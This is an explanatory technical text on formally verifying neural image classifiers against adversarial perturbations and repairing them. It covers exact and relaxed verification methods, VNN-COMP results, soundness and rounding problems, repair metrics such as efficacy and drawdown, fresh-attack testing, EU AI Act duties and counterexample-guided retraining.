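Each proof covers a single image, so a new image needs its own proof. A tester can repeat the verification on a whole test set to measure the network's certified accuracy. This is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within the budget alters the label.

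### Why exact verification is hard

Within the box, the input z to each ReLU stays between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes z on unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, because it may be active for some altered images and inactive for others.

If every neuron is stable, the margin is a linear function of the pixels in the box, and its smallest value there is the margin at x minus ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|, where wᵢ is the margin's slope for pixel value i. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum to explain adversarial examples. Each unstable neuron can double the number of linear pieces, so fifty of them could divide the box into as many as 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, pieces.

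Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and here one run of the network is enough to check a counterexample. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, since a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and nobody has found such a method.

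The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − ReLU(b − a − c)

equals 1 if this clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. The network's inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the construction needs another expression to rule these out. For x between 0 and 1, x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero at both ends and positive everywhere else. Suppose that a network has two outputs, the number of satisfied clauses and the sum of these checks. Some input makes every clause hold and the checks add up to zero exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

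This result also applies to convolutional networks. A convolution layer is a linear layer in which many weights are zero and the others repeat, and ReLUs can express max pooling, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set of 100 such 3-SAT networks, and three tools solved all of them. The competition also uses ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. Early verification runs on these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools answered all 186 questions about them, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

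### Exact methods

A network with one input is enough to compare the methods. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

m = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.5.

The margin m is x + 1.5 for x below zero and 1.5 for x above zero. Its smallest value is 0.5, at x = −1, so the network is robust. The neuron ReLU(x + 1) is stable because its input lies between 0 and 2, but ReLU(x) is unstable.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. To verify a network, the constraints describe the network, the box and the opposite of the desired property, which here is m ≤ 0. If they have no solution, the network is robust. In the example, m ≤ 0 would require ReLU(x) ≥ x + 1.5. If the neuron is inactive, x must be at most −1.5, which is outside the box, and if it is active, x ≥ x + 1.5, which is impossible.

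Reluplex, the SMT solver by Katz and colleagues, avoids trying both cases for every neuron. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear constraints. It first solves the linear constraints alone, treating the input and output of each ReLU as unrelated variables. Then it corrects the pairs that violate the ReLU rule, one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only if its pair keeps violating the rule. Its successor Marabou, which Katz, Huang and colleagues presented in 2019, also uses the network's layer structure to tighten the bounds on neurons and can divide a query among several processors. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, uses another technique from logic solvers to record each combination of active and inactive neurons that leads to a contradiction and skip every later case that contains it.

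Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) used mixed-integer programming in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. They described each unstable ReLU, with input z and output v, by a variable a that can only be 0 or 1 and four inequalities:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·a, v ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

The inequalities force v = z when a = 1 and v = 0 when a = 0. A general-purpose solver can then minimise the margin exactly. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1. The smallest margin is 0.5 when a = 0 and 1.5 when a = 1, so the overall minimum is 0.5.

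The amount of computation depends on how many of these variables the solver handles. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an encoding with one such variable for every ReLU becomes impractical for large networks. Stable neurons don't need one, so it helps to compute good bounds on every neuron before starting the solver.

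### Fast bounds

Interval bounds are the cheapest to compute. The verifier gives each pixel its range and works out the range of every neuron, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the lower bound combines the lowest inputs where the weights are positive with the highest where they are negative. A ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero. In the example, ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x) between 0 and 1, so

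m ≥ 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

The proof fails although the network is robust. A margin of −0.5 would require x = −1 in one neuron and x = 1 in the other, which interval bounds allow because they don't track that both neurons receive the same x. In a deep network these errors build up. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that every unstable ReLU adds imprecision, which compounds from layer to layer and often leaves the final bounds too loose to be conclusive.

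Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared input. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, give them as

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range from l to u. With l = −1 and u = 1, it gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. Therefore

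m ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = x/2 + 1 ≥ 0.5,

and the proof succeeds. Here the bound even equals the true minimum. The upper line also follows from the four integer-programming inequalities if a may take any value between 0 and 1, so linear relaxation is a looser version of the exact problem.

CROWN (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) and DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019) apply this idea to whole networks. They start from the margin and work backwards through the layers, replacing each ReLU with its upper line if its coefficient is negative and its lower line if it is positive. This leaves a linear function of the pixels, whose minimum over a box is easy to compute. The method is sound because each substitution can only lower the bound.

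Whether the proof succeeds can depend on the choice of α. Take the margin ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.25 for x between −1 and 1. Its smallest value is 0.25, at x = 0. Both α = 0 and α = 1 give a lower bound of −0.25, so the proof fails, but α = 1/2 cancels the x terms and gives exactly 0.25. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound.

Relaxation can also simplify the set of allowed attacks. An adversarial patch could go almost anywhere in an image, and checking every position is slow. Nakagawa and colleagues divided the image into groups of pixels and let the attacker change at most k groups. They replaced the choice of groups with a limit on the total change, which allows every original attack and some others. With a semidefinite relaxation, which also tracks products of pairs of neuron values, they verified 91% of the samples on an adversarially trained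 network, while earlier methods verified at most 70%.

### Branch and bound

Straight lines are not always enough. Consider a slightly different margin,

m = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) + 0.1.

The output is never below 0.1, but both neurons are now unstable. The best available lines are (x + 0.5)/2 below ReLU(x + 0.5) and (x + 1)/2 above ReLU(x). The first minus the second is always −0.25, so the lower bound on the output is −0.25 + 0.1 = −0.15 and the proof fails.

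Branch and bound splits the problem into parts and computes a new bound for each. For x between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is zero and ReLU(x + 0.5) is at least zero, so m ≥ 0.1. For x between 0 and 1, both neurons are active and m = 0.6. Since m is positive in both cases, one split is enough for a proof. Splitting the earlier example at x = 0 gives bounds of 0.5 on the left and 1.5 on the right, so its overall bound stays at 0.5.

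In a larger network, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two subproblems, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. It computes a bound for each, discards those with a positive bound, and splits the others again. The search ends when no subproblems remain or when the verifier finds a counterexample. The method is complete for ReLU networks, since each neuron needs splitting at most once on any path, but the number of subproblems can double with every split.

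For images, splitting neurons works better than splitting the box of pixel values. Halving the range of every value in a CIFAR-10 image once would produce 2³⁰⁷² smaller boxes, while the same step produces only 32 for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs.

A split adds a condition such as z ≥ 0, which the verifier must use. β-CROWN (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this by subtracting βz from the margin m, with β ≥ 0. In the half where z ≥ 0, m − βz is never larger than m, so any lower bound on m − βz is also a lower bound on m. The verifier then adjusts β to make the bound as high as possible. This takes only arithmetic that graphics processors do quickly, so a verifier can process many subproblems in parallel.

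The tool α,β-CROWN combines these methods. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neurons, and uses mixed-integer programming on some smaller networks.

If time runs out, the guarantee still holds for the subproblems already proved. Björklund and colleagues used similar splits to estimate the share of a region that is certain to get the right label. This share is useful when disturbances are random, but it does not establish local robustness, because an attacker can target the rest of the region.

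### What verifiers can prove today

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing. The best tool on each set of instances gets 100 points and the others get proportionally fewer, so the maximum score in the 2025 regular track, which had 16 sets, was 1,600.

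Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2, PyRAT with 1,228.4 and CORA with 987.2. NNV, nnenum and SobolBox followed. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on the same design, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors.

The table shows the results on three sets of convolutional networks. CIFAR-100 has 32 × 32 images in 100 classes, and TinyImageNet has 64 × 64 images in 200 classes. VGG16 is an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters. "Unsolved" covers timeouts, crashes and "unknown" answers. The table leaves out NNV because other tools found counterexamples to many of its proofs on CIFAR-100. It also leaves out some tools that solved few instances.

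| Networks | Tool | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Penalised | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 200 instances | α,β-CROWN | 100 | 29 | 0 | 71 |
| | NeuralSAT | 87 | 25 | 4 | 84 |
| | PyRAT | 61 | 25 | 0 | 114 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 instances | α,β-CROWN | 137 | 38 | 0 | 25 |
| | NeuralSAT | 116 | 37 | 1 | 46 |
| | PyRAT | 68 | 35 | 0 | 97 |
| VGG16, 18 instances | α,β-CROWN | 17 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
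| | nnenum | 14 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| | PyRAT | 13 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

These counts are not certified accuracies, because the organisers don't draw the instances at random. The α,β-CROWN team, which supplied the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets, removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify and kept only a small proportion with known adversarial examples, so the remaining images are the difficult ones. However, these networks were trained using plain CROWN, which makes proofs easier.

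The perfect score on VGG16 covers only 18 properties, which allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN can evidently process a network of this size, but the result doesn't establish that ImageNet networks can be verified at the usual budget of 4/255.

The 2026 competition had thirteen tools and 24 sets of instances in its regular track, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to Vibecheck, a newcomer that developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then CROWN and α-CROWN without any branching, came ninth. Its developer entered it partly to identify sets of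 instances that have become too easy.

### What makes a network hard to verify

Convolution layers have few weights but many neurons. A layer of 64 filters, each 3 × 3, applied to a 32 × 32 colour image with padding at the borders, has only 1,792 weights and biases but produces 65,536 numbers, each with its own ReLU. An entire ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Meng, Bai and colleagues note in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that most studies of robustness verification considered only fully connected networks, so their results may not carry over to convolutional ones.

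Memory is another limit. Writing one linear bound for each of the 65,536 neurons in terms of all 3,072 pixel values takes about 200 million coefficients, or 0.8 gigabytes. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture, the same layer would need almost two terabytes, but the graphics processor most VNN-COMP teams chose has 24 gigabytes. A verifier can save space in early layers, where each neuron depends on only a few pixels, but neurons in deeper layers depend on much more of the picture.

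Ordinary training makes verification harder for two reasons. First, many images have adversarial examples at the usual budgets, so no proof of robustness exists for them. Second, even where the network is robust, its bounds may be too loose to prove it. Suppose a neuron in the first layer has 27 weights of average size 0.1. With ε = 8/255, its input can move by up to 27 × 0.1 × 0.0314, or 0.085, in either direction. If each neuron in the next layer has 576 weights of average size 0.05, its interval extends up to 28.8 times as far, or about 2.4. One more such layer brings this to about 70. Almost every neuron is then unstable. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this growth, whereas training for provable robustness penalises loose bounds directly.

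Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built the ReluSplitter test set for VNN-COMP with a program that rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable but the network still computes the same function. The rewritten network has the same adversarial examples as the original, but it is harder to verify. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends partly on how the network computes its scores, and a failed proof is weak evidence that an adversarial example exists.

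Pruning removes parts of a trained network, which can make it easier to verify. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues tested it with complete verifiers in a 2020 study. Guidotti (2021), in *Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, reports that the pruned networks were much easier to verify and had accuracy and robustness comparable to the originals. Removing whole neurons seemed to help more than removing single weights, because removing a neuron also removes its ReLU and the corresponding constraint in the verification problem, while removing a weight only shortens a constraint. In a convolutional network, the corresponding step is to remove a whole filter. Removing one that produces a 24 × 24 feature map eliminates 576 ReLUs.

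A proof about the pruned network doesn't apply to the original. Guidotti assumed that engineers would deploy the pruned one, and in 2021 he still planned to establish a formal connection between the two. Pruning may also have a drawback if Bubeck and Sellke are right that a network needs many parameters to fit its training data smoothly.

### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right and 1 if it subtracts first. Different processors add up the terms of a neuron in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different scores on different machines. Rounding inside the verifier can also push a bound from just below zero to just above it. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.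 If a tool ignores rounding, its proofs are uncertain when the margin is tiny.

This problem affected the competition scores in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that fooled a network on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed the violation by up to 0.000001. With the tolerance, the number of penalised answers rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA.

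NNV's results on CIFAR-100 changed the most. Without a tolerance, it ranked first, with 190 proofs on 200 instances and no penalties. But α,β-CROWN had reported 29 counterexamples on the same instances, so the two tools' results must have conflicted on at least 19 of them. With the tolerance, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong, and its score on this set fell from 100 to 0. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these 19 results.

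The 2026 rules now require the altered image to lie exactly within the budget, but they allow a small rounding error in the network's output, which the organisers compute with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that misses the required output by at most 0.0001 still earns full points, but it can't be used to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on how the computer runs the network.

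Verifiers also have bugs, which are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. SoundnessBench, another test set from the α,β-CROWN team, consists of networks with planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding, so any claimed proof that no counterexample exists is wrong. In 2025, NeuralSAT made 12 such false claims and CORA made 18, while α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. Because the α,β-CROWN team designed the test, its perfect score deserves less weight than the other tools' errors.

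Accepting a proof currently requires trusting a large program, while accepting a counterexample does not. Kaulen and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. This checker could be much simpler than the verifier and use exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. It would still only check proofs about the network as a mathematical function, whose outputs can differ slightly from those a particular chip computes.

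## What does it mean to repair a network?

A counterexample or successful attack gives an engineer one image the network gets wrong. Repair means changing the network so that it meets a specification it violated, while keeping its other behaviour. Whether a repair counts as a success depends on how many images the specification covers and who chooses the test images afterwards.

### How faulty inputs come to light

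In research, faulty inputs usually come from a verifier or an attack. Both start from a test image that already has a correct label, so the engineer knows which label the repaired network should output. A verifier that works with loose bounds may also report spurious counterexamples, which the network labels correctly. In *Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Guidotti planned to use the spurious counterexamples to refine the verifier's bounds and to pass only the genuine ones to a repair method.

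Outside the laboratory, an attacker may control only the object in front of the camera. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs, and printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade face recognition or pass for someone else. Such a change has to work at different distances and angles and in different light, so an attacker can optimise it over many transformed copies of the picture at once.

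In March 2019, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab showed on a closed road course that stickers on the road surface could make a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes warnings about security flaws, cites the demonstration in *Vulnerability Note VU#425163* (2020) and mentions similar attacks with projected images in January 2020. The note is evidence that the attack can work, but it gives no success rate. A repair specified with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which limits how much each pixel value can change, doesn't cover stickers.

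Real attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector that sends low-confidence images to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these images, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring pictures, without optimising anything. The true number may be higher, because the analysts never see attacks that the detector misclassifies with high confidence.

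Users may also report mistakes on pictures that nobody has altered. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) shows a photograph of a fox squirrel that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network for ImageNet, labelled "sea lion" with 99% confidence. The photograph comes from a collection of unaltered photographs that image classifiers commonly get wrong. A version of SqueezeNet limited to nine classes correctly labelled 93.6% of ordinary photographs, but only 18.6% of the collection's 752 photographs in those classes. The same repair methods apply to these mistakes, although they are not adversarial examples.

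### Why a software patch is an imperfect model

Suppose a program crashes on any file name longer than 255 characters because a programmer forgot to check the length. A patch that adds the check catches every such name without anyone having to list them, and the program treats all other names exactly as before.

A trained network has no such missing line. Its answer to one image depends on many weights, and each weight also affects its answers to other images. Changing one filter weight to correct a single 7 may alter the scores of all 10,000 MNIST test digits. Nobody has an exact rule for what a 7 looks like, so an engineer can't write that rule into a check either.

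Unlike a normal security advisory, VU#425163 doesn't name a product, the affected versions or a fix, because CERT/CC regards the problem as "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and not in any one product. CERT/CC notified no vendors and left the severity rating blank. It estimates that known attacks take between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing, and it knows of no specific practical solution. It recommends adversarial training, tests against known attacks, and conventional safeguards around the model. It calls adversarial training the only well-tested defence, but warns that a model trained this way may still be vulnerable.

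Untrained networks with random weights also have adversarial examples, so CERT/CC overstates its case when it blames training by gradient descent. Verifiers have also proved, for particular networks and images, that no change up to a given size alters the classification. CERT/CC therefore also overstates its case when it claims that an attacker who can interact with a classifier trained this way can always fool it, since its formal definition allows the change to be arbitrarily small.

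The practical advice has aged better. Five years later, Vassilev and colleagues named three classes of defence that had proved resilient:

- adversarial training
- randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label
- formal verification

They add that all of these trade accuracy against robustness and need extra computing, and they call the design of defences "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". None of the three resembles a patch, because adversarial training normally produces a whole new set of weights, smoothing changes how the network is used, and verification by itself leaves the network unchanged. In 2021, Guidotti still described how to efficiently repair a network with a proven fault as an open question.

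### Which inputs should the repair cover?

Let g(x) be the label the repaired network gives to input x. Suppose an engineer has n adversarial examples x′₁, …, x′ₙ, made from images x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ. The repair can have any of three scopes.

| Scope | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The listed inputs | g(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ for every i | Run the network on n inputs |
| Every input near the listed images | g(x′) = yᵢ for every i and every x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε | Verify local robustness at n images |
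| Every input near images not yet seen | The same property, for as many future images as possible | Attack and verify test images that the repair did not use |

Point repair corrects the listed inputs. It is the easiest kind of repair to check, but it guarantees the least. One CIFAR-10 image has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ variants in which no pixel value changes by more than 8/255, so correcting a billion of them would cover about one in 10³⁷⁷¹.

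Most of the other variants may already have the right label, and correcting one input often corrects some of its neighbours too. But an attacker needs only one variant that is still mislabelled. Region repair removes this risk for the listed images by correcting every input near them.

A region can contain infinitely many inputs and still be small. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a digit-recognition network for every amount of fog between a clear picture and a foggy one. These pictures lie along a line, whereas the pictures within a fixed ℓ∞ distance of a digit fill a 784-dimensional box.

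Once the network is in use, nearly all its inputs will be images that weren't among those repaired. A perfect region repair of 100 images could leave every other image as vulnerable as before. The engineer can't know future images in advance, so they have to estimate the network's accuracy on them from a sample. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is at most about one percentage point either way, at 95% confidence. This estimate holds only if future images resemble the test images.

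### What should a good repair achieve?

Sotoudeh and Thakur set four requirements for network repair. The repaired network should correctly label the inputs given to the repair method (efficacy) and inputs similar to them (generalisation). It should behave as before on dissimilar inputs (locality), and the repair method should run in a reasonable time (efficiency).

To measure the first three, they use a repair set R, a generalisation set G of similar inputs, and a drawdown set D of unrelated inputs. G and D have no inputs in common with R. If a is the accuracy before the repair and a′ the accuracy after it, then

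efficacy = a′(R),

generalisation = a′(G) − a(G),

drawdown = a(D) − a′(D).

Drawdown is the accuracy lost on unrelated inputs, so a lower figure is better, and a negative one means that the network improved.

For example, the digit network labelled 19.5% of 10,000 foggy test digits correctly. After one repair using 100 other digits, it labelled 65.5% correctly, a generalisation of 46 percentage points. Its accuracy on the clear versions of the test digits fell by 5.9 points, which is the drawdown.

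A repair can have low drawdown and still fail to correct the network's errors. Sotoudeh and Thakur also tested a cautious form of further training on SqueezeNet, adjusting one layer and stopping early. In a run with all 752 photographs prone to misclassification, drawdown was −0.4 points, an apparent improvement of two images in a drawdown set of about 500. But efficacy was 18.2%, slightly below the 18.6% accuracy before the repair. They couldn't measure generalisation in this test because the photographs had no common fault from which to build a set of similar inputs.

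Drawdown is also a looser test than locality. If a repair causes the network to misclassify 300 of 10,000 unrelated images that it used to get right, and corrects 300 others, its drawdown is zero, even though the network now labels 600 images differently. Someone who relied on the old behaviour would want to know how many labels changed as well as the net drop in accuracy.

Adversarial examples make locality harder to achieve. An altered image may differ from its original by no more than eight brightness levels in any pixel value, yet the repair has to change the network's label for the altered image without changing its label for the original.

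### The fresh-attack test

A generalisation set is usually a fixed collection of inputs, but an attacker can study the repaired network and compute new ones. To test whether the repair withstands these new inputs, an engineer needs a fresh attack, which is computed against the repaired network rather than reusing the old examples.

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show the difference. Let an attacker change them by δ₁ and δ₂, each at most 1 in size, and let the margin of the correct class be

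m = 1 − δ₁ − δ₂.

The unaltered image has a margin of 1. The worst attack is δ₁ = δ₂ = 1, which gives a margin of −1 and a wrong label. Suppose that a repair changes one weight, so that

m = 1 − δ₁ + 0.5δ₂.

The old adversarial example now has a margin of 0.5, and the unaltered image still has a margin of 1, so the network labels both correctly. But a new attack with δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = −1 gives a margin of −0.5. That input had a margin of 1 before the repair, so the repair created this error. To withstand every attack, the network would need weights whose sizes add up to less than 1, and the repair only reduced that sum from 2 to 1.5.

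The next table shows invented results for a CIFAR-10 network. A tester attacks 2,000 correctly labelled test images at ε = 8/255 and succeeds on all of them. The tester then gives 1,000 of the adversarial examples to the repair method and holds back the other 1,000.

| Test | Correct before repair | Correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 adversarial examples given to the repair method | 0% | 100% |
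| 1,000 old adversarial examples held back | 0% | 82% |
| 8,000 other test images, unaltered | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| Fresh attack on the images behind the repaired examples | 0% | 3% |
| Fresh attack on the images behind the held-back examples | 0% | 2% |

The top three rows describe an excellent repair, with 100% efficacy, a generalisation of 82 points and a drawdown of 1.2 points. The bottom two show that an attacker can still fool the network on almost every image. The generalisation figure means only that the repair also works against other examples produced by the old attack. Those examples exploited the old weights, and the repair may have removed a weakness they shared but left others in place.

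In *Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, Guidotti describes how he and his colleagues attacked convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method and then repaired them. They kept the convolution layers, replaced the fully connected layers with a simpler regression model, and used mixed-integer programming to adjust only that model's parameters. The repaired networks withstood the adversarial examples in the optimisation problem and others generated before the repair, but they were still not robust to the attack in general. Testing them only on those earlier examples would not have revealed this. Guidotti's summary gives no percentages, so the size of the failure is unclear.

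A fair test of a repaired network is a new attack that starts again from the unaltered images, with the same norm and perturbation limit as the original attack and at least as much computing. It should include images that the repair never used. If the repair added a component, such as a second network that corrects the first, the attack has to target the whole system.

A stronger test is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to try to break their own proposed defences, because many look powerful until someone tries an unforeseen type of attack. Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 existing defences with adaptive attacks. Surviving such an attack still doesn't prove that the repaired network is robust.

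Vassilev and colleagues also recommend plotting accuracy and robustness together for each method. If one repair gives higher clean accuracy and another gives higher robust accuracy, the choice between them depends on what the network is for.

### What the repairer may lack

The engineer who finds the fault may not have the original training images. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that these may be private medical records or valuable intellectual property, or may have been lost. Privacy rules may also have required a company to delete them. The engineer can then train the network further on the faulty inputs alone, but this may make it forget what it learned from the original images. The engineer still needs some ordinary labelled images to measure drawdown.

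Computing power can also be scarce. In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote that training SqueezeNet takes days or weeks on the best hardware, although it has only 727,626 parameters. Training also requires choosing settings such as the step size. When a run fails, the engineer can't tell whether no good repair exists or whether different settings would have found one. Region repair also requires proofs, which even the best verifiers can't always complete in time.

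A repair also needs the correct answer for every input it covers. When the allowed change is small, engineers assume that the altered image keeps the label of the original. This is reasonable for a change of eight brightness levels, but less so for fog, which can be thick enough to hide the digit. Images from users arrive without labels, so a person has to supply them.

Requirements can also contradict each other. If two images with different labels differ by no more than 2ε in every pixel value, the regions around them overlap, and no network can give both labels to an image in the overlap.

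Sometimes more than one answer is acceptable. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a network for avoiding aircraft collisions under a safety rule that allowed either of two instructions to the pilot. Their method couldn't express this choice, so at each input point they required whichever of the two the faulty network already scored higher. Any network that meets this stricter requirement also obeys the rule, but a repair method might miss a solution that the rule allows.

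A customer who can use a network only through an online service can't change its weights. The customer can only check or alter the inputs, or ask the provider for a repair.

### What EU law requires

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised people who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, explicitly including adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err).

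Article 15 deals separately with errors and faults that arise without an attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns natural changes in the data. On this reading, the fox squirrel is a problem of non-adversarial robustness, while a deliberately altered image is a cybersecurity problem.

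The article doesn't specify a norm, budget or minimum robust accuracy, so it doesn't settle whether correcting a list of known adversarial examples is enough. It requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Still, a provider would find it hard to call a repaired network resilient if a new attack succeeded against it. Providers must also state their system's accuracy in its instructions for use, so a repair with a large drawdown could make the published figure wrong.

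These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review (2026). The starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk systems built into products already covered by EU safety law is now 2 August 2028, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing the technical standards meant to help providers comply.

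## Does retraining on adversarial examples fix the network?

The simplest remedy is to add the adversarial examples, correctly labelled, to the training data and retrain the network. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* that this usually makes a network more robust but doesn't guarantee that it is correct, and that adaptive attacks often defeat the retrained network.

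### Why one round is not enough

Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs and the margin of the correct class is m = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The image is x = (1.5, 0.25), both weights are 1, and an attacker can change each input by up to 1. The clean image has a margin of 1.75. Lowering both inputs by 1 gives (0.5, −0.75), which has a margin of −0.25, so the classifier mislabels it.

An engineer now trains the classifier on both the clean image and this adversarial example. Training tends towards weights in the ratio 1 to −1, because these give the two inputs the largest shared margin for weights of a given overall size. The weight on x₂, which had been too large and positive, is now negative. With weights of 1 and −1, both inputs have a margin of 1.25, but a new attack can lower x₁ and raise x₂ to reach (0.5, 1.25), where the margin is −0.75.

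If the engineer also adds the second adversarial example and retrains, w₂ goes to zero. With weights of 1 and 0, the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere within the budget, so two rounds of searching and retraining have removed all adversarial examples near this image.

### The counterexample loop

Pulina and Tacchella (2010) and Dreossi and colleagues (2018) turned this alternation of search and retraining into a general method. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, asked whether such a loop always ends. They write the repair as an optimisation problem:

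minimise J(θ) subject to m(θ, x′) ≥ 0 for every x′ in X.

Here θ stands for the weights, X is the set of inputs the repair must cover, and m is the margin. J measures what the engineer wants to preserve, such as low training loss or closeness to the old weights. The problem is difficult because X contains infinitely many inputs, each with its own constraint.

The loop works with a finite list of constraints instead. It finds weights that minimise J while satisfying the constraints on the list, and then a verifier looks for the input in X with the smallest margin. If that margin is negative, the input goes on the list and the loop repeats. Otherwise, the loop ends. Boetius and colleagues proved that the final weights solve the full problem, at least locally. The engineer then has a proof that the network meets the specification and some assurance that the repair preserved what J measures.

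The table gives their results on whether the loop ends. The first four rows are for a verifier that always returns the worst counterexample, the one with the smallest margin.

| Model | Inputs covered | Is the loop certain to end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear support vector machine, deep network without activation functions | A bounded region with flat sides | Yes |
| Linear classifier or single ReLU neuron | A box | Yes |
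| Neural network | A bounded set | Unknown |
| Neural network | An unbounded set | No |
| Any model, if the verifier returns any counterexample it finds | Any set | No |

For the simple models, the proofs that the loop ends rely on the fact that a linear function takes its smallest value over a box at a corner, so the worst counterexample is always a corner. There are finitely many corners, and once one is on the list, the new weights must handle it correctly. The two-input example has four corners, and the loop needed two of them. The box around an MNIST digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶, so the loop could run for a very long time before it ends.

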